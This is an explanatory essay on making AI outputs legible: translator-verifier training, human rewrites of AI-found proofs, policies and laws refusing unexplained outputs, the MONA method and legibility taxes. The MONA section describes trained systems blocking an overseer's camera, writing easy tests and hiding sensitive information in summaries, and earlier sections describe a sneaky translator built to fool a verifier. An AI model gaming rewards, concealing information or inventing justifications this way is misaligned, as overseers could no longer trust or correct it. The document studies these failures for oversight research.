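In the last column, convincing translations of wrong answers still get higher rewards than unconvincing ones. A standardised score in a group of four can't exceed about 1.7, so even the most convincing translation is penalised less than a below-average one, which gets −2. The translator does best by being slightly more convincing than average. This reward doesn't encourage translations that make the solver's mistake easy to see, which is what a reviewer would want.

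### What the experiment showed

Kim and Lee trained the translators and verifier for eight rounds, using 8,000 problems for each side. They then tested the models on 1,024 other problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy fell by a single problem. This shows that the translator learned to copy answers reliably, so it could hardly lose accuracy. The result doesn't establish whether the translations are easier to check, and there is little evidence on that.

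Kim and Lee did not run a human trial. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better structured over the rounds. The sneaky translator also needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier had become more robust.

One of their examples shows why a shorter explanation isn't always better. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126, then 42 + 126 = 168, which is correct. The final translation gives yesterday's 42 and today's 126, then "Answer: 168". The sneaky translator's final version has the same two steps but ends with "Answer: 126". Because the final translation omits the addition, readers have to supply the one step that separates the right answer from the wrong one. This is only one example, but a planted-error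 test would show whether the problem is common.

Such a test matters because 43% of the solver's answers are wrong, and the translator writes those up neatly too. Suppose reviewers accept 95% of the correct translations. If they also accept 10% of the wrong ones, about 7% of what they accept will be wrong. If they accept 40% of the wrong ones, about 24% will be. Nobody has measured how many wrong translations reviewers actually accept.

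The comparison with the ordinary game is also weaker than it looks. Legibility training lost about a quarter of the accuracy that training for correctness alone achieved in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, but about three fifths in Kim and Lee's version. Part of that larger loss may come from the lack of private reasoning mentioned earlier. The ordinary game also stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. A fairer comparison would use a current model that reasons privately and then writes its own explanation. If that model did as well as the solver and translator together, developers would need the private working space but not the second model.

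### People who rewrite AI proofs

In 2026, mathematicians and computer scientists began doing the work of Kim and Lee's translator themselves. Unlike the translator, they could reject a wrong result, improve a correct one, or replace part of the argument with a better one.

One case involves two standard algorithm problems. In 3SUM, the task is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. In all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), it is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points. The textbook methods take about *n*² and *n*³ steps, and many researchers assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using an algorithm that Claude had discovered. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to check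 and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model found the algorithm instead, writing 16 million tokens (word fragments) without human input.

Both problems reduce to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the result matter. Fast multiplication methods split the work into a tree of smaller multiplications and normally produce every entry. Claude's algorithm skips the branches that contribute only to unwanted entries. The difficult part is showing that this saves enough work.

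Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026 and they published their paper on 5 October, so the rewriting took five weeks at most. The proof they received was hard for non-experts to read, lacked many citations and included new derivations of some steps where a citation would have been enough. They kept essentially the same central algorithm but explained the older methods behind it and avoided the specialist language of tensors. They also replaced Claude's connections between the algorithm and the two problems with ones that other researchers had already published.

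The rewriting also produced new results. Alman and Vassilevska Williams developed a version that prepares the tables in advance and then quickly answers queries about single entries, and they used it to refute three more conjectures. After they finished the paper, an Anthropic model checked its main results in Lean.

To keep the paper simple, they left out slightly better exponents that they had found while working with Claude, because these required much more complicated algorithms. They also passed up a fairly easy improvement to the result for shortest paths. Their route through an intermediate problem keeps only a third of the saving, and a more direct one would have given an exponent of about 2.9983. This is a kind of legibility tax, but it is small, and anyone can recover the stronger results later by publishing the harder version.

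Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) report in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* that Karingula and Lovett used many AI agents to cut the central part of the argument from about 18 pages to 7, with slightly worse exponents. On 17 November, six weeks after the first paper, Chan and colleagues published their own solution to 3SUM, which takes about five pages and needs only a simple method of adding and subtracting overlapping groups.

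Their short proof covers less, since it handles only whole numbers and doesn't apply to shortest paths, and it uses random choices that leave a small chance of a wrong answer. But the simpler idea also works for the harder problems of finding five, seven or any larger odd number of entries with a given sum. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to extend their method to these. Chan and colleagues also found that someone had posted an AI-generated solution, verified in Lean, that seemed to use the same idea but had no human-written explanation.

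This translation may have gone unusually fast because the proof was close to what the experts already knew. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches, with different algebraic identities, and failed. A proof built from unfamiliar ideas might take much longer to translate.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output stays between 0 and 1. Under the conjecture, if such a polynomial has low degree and its output varies appreciably, at least one input must have an appreciable influence on the output. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis showed that the conjecture, if true, would rule out exponential quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs. In 2019 Aaronson wrote about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong, as he recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!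 (By AI, of course)* (2026).

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on 6 November 2026, with a complete Lean version. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system found the proof using a non-public Anthropic model. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day and then improved it twice, and that every version passed the formal check.

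Experts understood this proof much sooner than they could write a better explanation of it. By 8 November, Aaronson had reported that people had gone through the proof and understood it. On the same day, InternetUA reported that Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan were still studying it and preparing a shorter exposition. The four already knew the problem well, having earlier proved a special case.

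Some AI proofs remain only partly understood. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes a major assumption about how hard it is to satisfy a list of logical conditions, and has a Lean proof. Its page on the repository Hexagon lists the text as mainly AI-generated and the level of human understanding as "some parts". Listing the level of understanding helps readers because a Lean proof alone doesn't show whether anyone can explain the argument.

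### What translation cannot do

A translator can remove detours and unnecessary machinery, but it can't supply a short argument where none exists. Some theorems have short statements but only enormously long proofs. If there were a computable limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof, given the length of its statement, a program could decide whether any statement had a proof by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this for ordinary arithmetic, so there is no such limit.

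We can't tell from this which theorems lack short proofs. Even the shortened Riemann proof would take more than 200 hours to read at ten seconds a line, but it may have a much shorter equivalent that nobody has found. A developer therefore can't wait for proof that an output is impossible to translate, and needs to decide in advance how long to try translating it before treating it as opaque.

Outside mathematics, a conclusion may rest on many weak pieces of evidence. A model might recommend a bond-buying plan because of small patterns in thousands of economic records. A translator could write two clear pages about the three most important patterns, but if those three don't justify the plan, the pages are easier to read than the original reasoning and support the plan less well. An honest translator may have to say that no short justification is available.

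Kim and Lee's translator can't report this, or report that the solver made a mistake, because it loses reward if it doesn't give the solver's answer. A safer design would let the translator decline, and would count those cases as opaque outputs. That would leave fewer usable answers, but it would give the translator an alternative to inventing a justification.

A translation also may not faithfully explain how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee instruct the translator to use the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score, so training favours a different argument if it is more convincing. The 99.8% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the translator preserved the solver's reasoning.

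For a theorem, it hardly matters if the explanation differs from how the solver reached the result, because readers want to know whether the theorem is true and why. Alman and Vassilevska Williams replaced part of Claude's argument, and their paper is better for it. The difference matters more when people want to know what led a system to recommend a policy. A sound argument for the policy wouldn't show that the system recommended it for that reason. Developers who need evidence about the system should keep the solver's original working as well as the later explanation, even if few people can read the original.

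## Refusing or limiting outputs that nobody can explain

Some outputs stay opaque despite every attempt at training and translation. An organisation that imposes the checkable-only rule must decide what to refuse, who has to supply the explanation, and what happens to an output after a refusal. It should also expect people to try to get round the rule. A computer science conference, a large software project and several legislatures have made these decisions, mostly for reasons other than AI safety.

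### What the rule refuses

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the main annual conferences in theoretical computer science. Its programme committee's *Explaining the New Policies* describes a new kind of submission, in which AI has solved an important open problem but the authors understand neither the problem nor the reasons for studying it. For the 2027 conference, the committee limited each author to five submissions and made all submissions public under their authors' names. Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

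The theoretical computer science conference STOC can reject a correct paper because it is hard to follow. Its call for papers requires proofs that let a reader fully verify the main claims, and a clear account of the main ideas within the first 10 to 12 pages. Reviewers "should not be expected to reconstruct the central ideas of a paper" from an opaque presentation, and the committee may reject such a paper without a full review.

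STOC's requirement of a readable paper is in one respect stricter than the checkable-only rule, which a machine-checked proof can pass if the evaluator may use Lean. The Riemann proof came without a readable paper, so it would have failed at STOC. The committee wants people to learn from the talks, and Lean's confirmation that a proof is correct doesn't help them do that.

LLVM, a software project whose tools turn source code into runnable programs, refuses code that its contributor has not read. Contributors may use any tool, but they "must read and review all LLM-generated code or text" before asking anyone else to, and they should be able to answer questions about it. The policy is recent. In *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, Kleckner (2026) was still settling the wording in mid-January, after positive feedback from the project's council.

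The policy protects the time of the maintainers, who review contributions and keep the project running. Under its "golden rule", the benefit a contribution brings has to outweigh the reviewing time it uses up. If a review takes two hours and a good patch saves the project ten, more than one in five patches must be good for reviewing to be worthwhile. Contributors who read and test their patches can stay above that share, but people who forward unread AI output may not, and they can send fifty patches with almost no effort. LLVM calls such contributions "extractive". The term can also cover a patch that is very complex to review, if its likely benefit doesn't justify the effort, so the policy can exclude correct but opaque code.

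### Opaque models and unexplained decisions

In lending, legislators have to choose between banning models that nobody understands and only requiring lenders to explain their decisions. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to give specific reasons when they refuse credit or worsen the terms of an existing account. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

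In 2022 a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau circular in the Federal Register concluded that a lender breaks the law if its algorithm is so complex that it can't tell applicants specifically and accurately why it refused them. Lenders could not defend themselves by saying that they did not understand their own methods. A lender could still use a neural network that nobody fully understood, provided it could identify the principal reasons for each refusal.

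The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. It withdrew 67 guidance documents that day because it had adopted a policy of not issuing guidance. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, it did not question the content of any of them. The circular never bound lenders, and the Act and Regulation B remain in force. The CFPB's official interpretation still requires creditors to disclose the principal reasons for a denial, so a lender that can't identify those reasons would still seem to be breaking the law.

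European law reached a similar position through a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, but claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

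The court ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union, adds that handing over an algorithm is not enough. The legal site datenrecht.ch reports that a detailed description of every step is not enough either. The court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, a company might explain that it would have approved the same person after two more years at the same address.

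This standard is close to legibility, because it requires an explanation that helps a specific reader challenge the decision. The standard doesn't prohibit any type of model. But a company that can't determine how its model used someone's data can't give the explanation, so in practice it can't lawfully use that model for these decisions.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, such as one that assesses creditworthiness, to make a decision that significantly affects someone. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an employee made the final choice. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a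 separate part of the Act, on remedies, so anyone who wants to use it before those dates would need to check whether the postponement affects it.

Colorado chose a weaker requirement. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027 banks must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. A bank could do all this without knowing how its model combined the data.

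| Law | What a refused applicant can get | Can a lender comply if it can't explain its model? |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law | The principal reasons for the refusal | Only if it can still identify those reasons |
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | Which personal data the company used, and how | Only if it can still describe how it used the data |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Perhaps, if people made most of the decision |
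| Colorado's amended law | The data used, and a chance to correct it | Yes, as far as these duties go |

### Who must give the explanation

Some organisations require a person to answer for AI output. LLVM treats the contributor as the author and holds them fully accountable for the contribution, whatever tool wrote it. STOC accepts only human authors, and its *Author Video Instructions* require at least one of them to present the work and be visible in the recording. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, but an AI may not give the talk.

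Requiring submitters to explain their work also shifts some of the reviewing to them. A contributor who must understand each patch before sending it has a reason not to send large numbers of them.

A contributor's claim to understand the code is weak evidence that they do. The programmers who judged assertions for Kaufman and colleagues were about as confident when wrong as when right. LLVM's reviewers can ask questions, which test understanding better. STOC's video is a prepared talk of 20 to 30 minutes, so reviewers can't see from it how an author would handle an unexpected question.

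The company that makes a lending decision may not have built the model it uses. The phone company turned CK away, but Dun & Bradstreet produced the assessment, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain it. US law places the duty on the creditor, and Article 86 places it on the organisation using the system. A lender that buys a model therefore needs a contract that gives it enough information to explain each refusal. The developer usually knows more about how the model works, but only the lender knows how its staff used the score. A rule that covers both has to require the developer to give the lender the information it needs to write the explanation.

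Explanations can also contain secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that this conflicts with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An AI developer could use a similar arrangement when an explanation would reveal dangerous or confidential methods. The standard would then have to name the outside reviewers as the evaluator, since they would be checking the output instead of the ordinary user.

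### What happens after a refusal

A refusal may keep an output from being used, or only deny it a particular benefit. STOC treated a paper as withdrawn if its authors failed to upload a video by 16 November 2026. Reviewers may also reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, even though the committee's explanation of the policies describes the paper as the main thing under evaluation. A rejected paper loses its place at the conference, but anyone can still read it and use its algorithm, because all authors had to post their papers in a public online repository before submitting them. Denying a paper its place is enough for a conference, but a developer trying to keep hidden errors out of a power grid would have to block use of the output.

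An LLVM maintainer who thinks a contribution breaks the policy posts a standard reply asking for more justification. The contributor can then make the patch smaller, simpler or more useful. If that fails, the maintainer refers the matter to moderators, who can lock the conversation. Maintainers can also label contributions that are not making progress as "extractive", so that other reviewers know not to spend time on them.

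Revising can get a good output accepted, for instance when the contributor splits 5,000 lines of code into twenty patches that people can follow. But it also gives a bad output more chances to get past the reviewers, as with the checker that faced 20 attempts. Reviewers should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep earlier versions, so they can see whether the contributor fixed a fault or just made it harder to spot.

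Some contributions deserve different treatment. LLVM's policy cites as a good example a patch with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a change made by a compiler preserves what a program does. The proof provides another way to check the patch. The policy also makes an exception for a bot that maintains some of the project's build files, partly with language models. The bot's task is narrow, and many mistakes in it would show up as a failed build. Accepting other unexplained outputs based on their measured results is a separate decision with its own risks.

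When the output is a refusal, as in lending, rejecting it for lack of an explanation doesn't give the applicant a loan. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information. The city authority responsible for enforcing that decision declined to act, although the company had told her nothing more. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian decision, and its ruling concerned her right to an explanation, not to the contract. An organisation that wants the rule to help such people should set a deadline for the explanation and specify what happens if it is missed. For example, if no adequate explanation arrives within 30 days, a person could decide the application again without the model.

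### Whether the limits reduced submissions

STOC's rules were also meant to keep AI-assisted mathematics from overwhelming reviewers. Each of the two previous conferences received about 800 papers, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new limits. In early November 2026, STOC's public list showed 1,665, about double the earlier number and slightly above the expected range.

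This doesn't prove that the rules failed, because submissions were rising elsewhere too, and STOC might have received even more papers without its limits. The committee reports increases of 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, submissions rose from 20,000 to 60,000, even though ICLR had limited authors to 20 papers each and newcomers to one. A cap of five doesn't stop someone from submitting two AI-written papers, or many new people from submitting one each.

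The videos add work for reviewers, but not an impossible amount. Watching all 1,665 once would take between 555 and about 830 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members. If three people watched each video, each member would watch 17 to 25 hours. Reviewers don't have to watch any of the videos, so the committee could save time by using them mainly for papers whose authors may not understand their own work.

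STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the videos identify such authors. The committee could test this by recording some researchers explaining proofs they developed themselves and others explaining AI-written proofs after a few days of preparation. If reviewers can't tell the two groups apart, a good video is weak evidence of understanding. FOCS, another leading theory conference, is following the same problem. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) are asking its community about possible changes to the review process.

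### Rewarding only what an overseer approves in advance

Developers can apply a similar rule during training by withholding reward from plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for what happens later. If *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, training favours actions that maximise

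*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A system can therefore learn a strange first step because it leads to a large reward ten steps later, even if nobody can see why it works.

MONA removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgment of the action. Training then favours actions that maximise

*r*ᴵₜ + *r*ᴬₜ

Here *r*ᴵₜ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬₜ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The system can still learn long plans, but only when each step looks useful to the overseer.

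One of the three test environments was a small grid in which a program was supposed to push a single box into a hole. The program earned a point for each box it pushed in, and a camera was meant to end the episode once it detected a box in the hole. With ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera's view with a box and then push in more than one. If blocking the camera earns nothing immediately but makes one extra point possible later, ordinary training credits the blocking move with that point, discounted for the delay. Under MONA, the move's only reward is the overseer's approval, and an overseer who sees no purpose in the move gives none, even without realising that the program is tampering with the camera.

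The other two environments gave language models two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward when the program passed the tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. In the other, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing a sensitive detail about the applicant, then make a decision from its summary. Ordinary training encouraged it to hide information about that detail in the summary. MONA prevented the unwanted strategy in all three environments, although the researchers gave it no extra information about which strategies were cheating.

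Training a system with MONA can discourage good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise. This is the method's real drawback. The system may also earn less measured reward because it doesn't cheat, but that shouldn't count against the method. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators first thought was a mistake, but it helped the program win. An overseer who shared the commentators' opinion would have discouraged that move. Suppose an overseer values an unfamiliar plan at 2 and a familiar one at 4, when they are really worth 10 and 4. MONA will favour the familiar plan, which is worth 6 less. The experiments show little about how often this happens in difficult work, because people already knew what good behaviour looked like in all three settings.

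MONA also doesn't stop a system from cheating within one step, for example by writing a misleading justification that wins the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an easier problem, since the overseer has only one action to examine. The overseer also has to judge the action by its expected value, because overseers who learn to approve whatever has led to high scores before will again reward opaque plans.

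### Written instructions to the model

Developers also tell their models to keep work understandable. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should think and behave, Anthropic asks Claude to give heavy weight, when it helps develop AI, to keeping both its own work and the models it helps build legible to people. Anthropic also expects that Claude may have to take active steps to keep its work open to human oversight, because it works so quickly. OpenAI's Model Spec, as reorganised in October 2026, has faithfulness to human intent as its foundation and makes the model's conduct subject to human oversight. Honesty and transparency together form another of its five values.

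These instructions can influence far more work than any committee could review, including small decisions in the middle of a long task. But a value the model must weigh against others is weaker than a rule that rejects every opaque output. A value such as transparency also doesn't specify who must be able to follow the work, how long they have, or how many errors they may miss. A developer can't tell from the wording whether the model complies. A planted-error test on the model's ordinary work would be better evidence, especially on long tasks that nobody asked it to explain.

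### Explanations invented afterwards

People can comply with these rules without serving their purpose. An STOC author could read out a script that an AI had written, and an LLVM contributor could paste a reviewer's questions into a chatbot and send back the answers. LLVM discourages this and strongly recommends that contributors write their own patch descriptions, but a reviewer can't easily tell whether they did. A lender might have an employee approve every automated result, because the GDPR's limits apply to solely automated decisions. The Court of Justice partly closed this gap in 2023, when it ruled in SCHUFA that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

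Critics can also object that a duty to explain rewards whoever tells the most plausible story after the event. The seriousness of this objection depends on what the explanation is for. For a theorem, it hardly matters whether the explanation follows the route the AI took. The worry at STOC is instead that the presenter doesn't understand the explanation. A short live conversation would test the presenter's understanding better than a video, particularly if reviewers asked which step would fail without a certain assumption.

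A loan applicant who wants to correct a mistake, or to find out whether the lender discriminated, needs the reasons that produced the decision. In the US, the official interpretations of Regulation B require reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a lender may not just tick the nearest reason on a sample form. A second circular, CFPB (2023), applied this point to AI models, but the bureau has since withdrawn it too. The lender must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if its connection with credit is unclear, but need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. The explanation is therefore faithful but incomplete, and it may not help the applicant judge whether the decision was sensible.

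Lenders with complex models may generate reasons with a simpler method that approximates the model. The 2022 circular warned that lenders must be able to validate such approximations, and that this may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. The overall rate of agreement between a model and its approximation can be misleading. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and refuses 100, and a simpler model reaches the same decision in 95% of cases. If all 50 disagreements were among the refusals, half of the refused applicants would get reasons from a model that would have approved them. The lender should at least measure agreement on refusals separately.

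An explanation is harder to invent when other people can test it. If a company says it rejected an application because the applicant had spent too little time at their current address, a regulator can change that entry and run the model again. If the model still rejects the application, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. If the model approves it, the reason has some support, but the model may also have relied on something the company left out.

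The expert appointed by the Vienna court in CK's case proposed a more demanding test. Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose the data it used, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. It would also have to list scores produced by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. CK could then check the formula against other people's scores, which an explanation invented for her case alone probably would not match. Those scores might be other people's personal data, so under the court's ruling an authority or judge would have to decide how much of the list she could see.

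## Measuring the accuracy lost to legibility

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Jan Leike, 2022) describes three burdens that making an AI system safer can place on its developers and users. A performance tax means that the system does worse at some task than an unaligned version would. A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing and payments to people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment adds before release.

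Training for legibility can reduce performance, add to development costs and delay deployment. On school maths it lowered accuracy from about 80% to 60%, it needed extra models and experiments, and its rounds of training had to run one after another. Leike thinks most of the development cost of alignment doesn't depend on the model's size. He roughly guessed that for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, this cost was 5–20% of the cost of developing its predecessor, GPT-3. That expense is mostly one-off, whereas the loss of performance affects users every time they run the system.

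The performance tax can also be negative. On ordinary requests, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers therefore have to measure how legibility affects performance rather than assume that it reduces it.

### Counting the loss in computing

A drop in a test score is hard to compare with other drawbacks. Leike proposes measuring the extra computing the aligned model needs at the time of use to match the original score. If it needs *T*% more, the tax is *T*%. One way to use the extra computing is to have the model write several answers and keep the best. Always taking the best of two doubles the computing, so the tax is 100%.

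The tax in Leike's second example should be 30%, not the 40% given in his post. The model in that example needs the best of four answers on 10% of tasks, so it generates three extra answers on a tenth of them. Leike gets 40% by counting the original answer as extra. By that method, a model that needs the best of two answers on every task would have a 200% tax instead of 100%.

The same method can express the drop from 80% to 60% as extra computing. Suppose the legible model has a 60% chance of solving each problem, its tries are independent, and a perfect selector keeps a correct answer if there is one. Two tries both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so a second try raises accuracy to 84%. This exceeds the 80% target, so the tax is at most 100% extra computing. If the selector checks the first try and the model retries only the 40% of problems it got wrong, accuracy still reaches 84%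 with 40% more computing. Reaching exactly 80% takes about 33% more.

These figures are optimistic because a model that fails on a problem once is likely to fail on it again. The benefit of more tries depends on how the failures are distributed, even when the average for a single try stays at 60%:

| How the model's successes are distributed | One try | Best of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
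| 60% chance on every problem | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 90% on half the problems, 30% on the rest | 60% | 75% | 83% |
| Always solves 60% of problems, never the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the middle row, the model needs a third try on many problems, so a developer who gives every problem the same number of tries has an overhead of more than 100%. In the last row, retrying doesn't help, no matter how many tries the model gets.

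Real models repeat their errors. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that R1-Zero solved 77.9% of problems from an American maths competition on a single try. Taking the most common answer over repeated tries raised this only to 86.7%. If each try had an independent 77.9% chance of being right on every problem, a majority vote among 16 tries would be right about 99% of the time. The model must therefore have usually got some problems wrong.

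The selector also makes mistakes. With two independent tries that are each right 60% of the time, exactly one is right on 48% of problems. To reach 80% overall, the selector has to pick the right one on about 92% of those problems, and a selector that guesses leaves accuracy at 60%. A verifier that uses a thousandth of the prover's computing adds almost nothing to the bill, but a human reviewer who has to read twice as many solutions may cost far more than the computing.

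Counting tries can also overstate the tax, because tries differ in length. Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only model wrote longer solutions as training went on. If its solutions were twice as long as the legible model's, the legible model could make two tries with the same number of tokens as one of the correctness-only model's. A better measure is the number of tokens each model writes, adjusted for the model's size.

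OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* uses a similar measure for the reasoning that a model writes before answering. According to the paper, a small model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and the smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing a "monitorability tax". This comparison doesn't assume a perfect selector, since both models reach about the same capability without one.

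The tolerable tax depends on the use. Leike argues that AI systems doing safety research can bear a much heavier tax than products that compete for customers. Suppose the research needed for a new AI system would cost 1% as much as developing the system. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer might still afford. The example assumes that the new system doesn't carry a much larger tax than the last one. Otherwise, the taxes would compound from one generation to the next.

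### Measurements on reasoning text

Most measurements since then concern the model's reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The checkable-only rule doesn't require a legible trace if the model also supplies a solution that people can check. But training that rewards only correct answers shapes the trace directly, so a conflict between accuracy and legibility is likely to appear in the trace.

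DeepSeek-AI ran the cleanest comparison. R1-Zero had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace. For its successor, R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

To measure the lost accuracy, the developers trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for consistent language. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With it, the model's language stayed consistent, its maths score stayed about level and its coding score fell slightly. The developers kept the reward because people find the result more readable.

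The experiment isolates the effect of keeping a trace in one language, which is only a small part of legibility. A trace can be entirely in English and still make no sense, and a reader who knows both languages may not mind a mixed one. The developers also ran the comparison on the small model, not on R1, so the effect on R1's accuracy is unknown.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether the traces that help a model most are also the ones people find easiest to follow. They used 3,798 training questions and 950 test questions about which events happened at the same time. They trained two Llama and two Qwen models on four kinds of trace: R1's own, short summaries of those, explanations written afterwards, and correct traces generated by a simple program that picked out the relevant facts. Separately,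 100 people rated the traces, each seeing one kind for the same five questions.

R1's own traces produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, all except Qwen3-8B, but people rated them the hardest to follow. On a five-point scale, R1's traces scored 3.46 for "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion", while the program's traces scored 4.84. R1's traces scored 4.65 for mental demand, compared with 2.31 for the program's. The program's traces were the easiest to understand but among the least useful for training.

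This is weaker evidence of a legibility tax than it seems. The experiment measured how much another model learns from a trace, and a model may learn more from a long trace full of detours because it contains more. The experiment doesn't show that R1 would have answered less accurately if it had written more clearly. The raters also judged clarity and did not have to find errors, so a summary that reads well could earn a high rating while leaving out the step that went wrong. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to improve performance and produce explanations for people separately, which is the same division of labour as between a solver and a translator.

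### The best models and the most useful traces

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito measured the legibility of reasoning traces by how well a weak model could use them, rather than by opinion. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from a law school admissions test. They gave a weak model the beginning of a trace that had led to a correct answer and let it continue from there. They repeated this with longer and longer portions and averaged the weak model's accuracy over all of them. This average, which they call transfer utility, is high if the weak model can reach the right answer even from an early portion of the trace. The two main weak models had 3.8 billion and about 1 billion parameters.

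The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of the questions correctly but came 11th of 12 in transfer utility. The abstract says that the highest-performing models rank lowest. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B but not of the next group:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank in accuracy | Rank in transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 |
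| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. Comparing the overall ranks of all 12 models gives only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models. The two GPT-OSS models come from one developer, so their low ranks may reflect that developer's preference for short traces more than any general tradeoff between accuracy and legibility.

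Longer traces tended to have higher transfer utility (a correlation of 0.68), and OpenReasoning-32B wrote more than eight times as much as Gemma-3-12B. Unlike a weak model, a person might tire while reading 5,700 tokens of repetitive reasoning. No people judged the traces, so the ranking may not hold for human reviewers.

Another experiment is closer to the planted-error tests that the checkable-only rule requires. The researchers had a larger model insert a wrong answer in the middle of a trace and carry it through to the conclusion, then asked weak models to judge whether traces were correct. On maths, traces from models with high transfer utility were easier to judge. For the main weak model, the correlation between transfer utility and precision, the share of flagged traces that were actually wrong, was 0.90. The correlation was 0.87 when the mistakes were the strong models' own.

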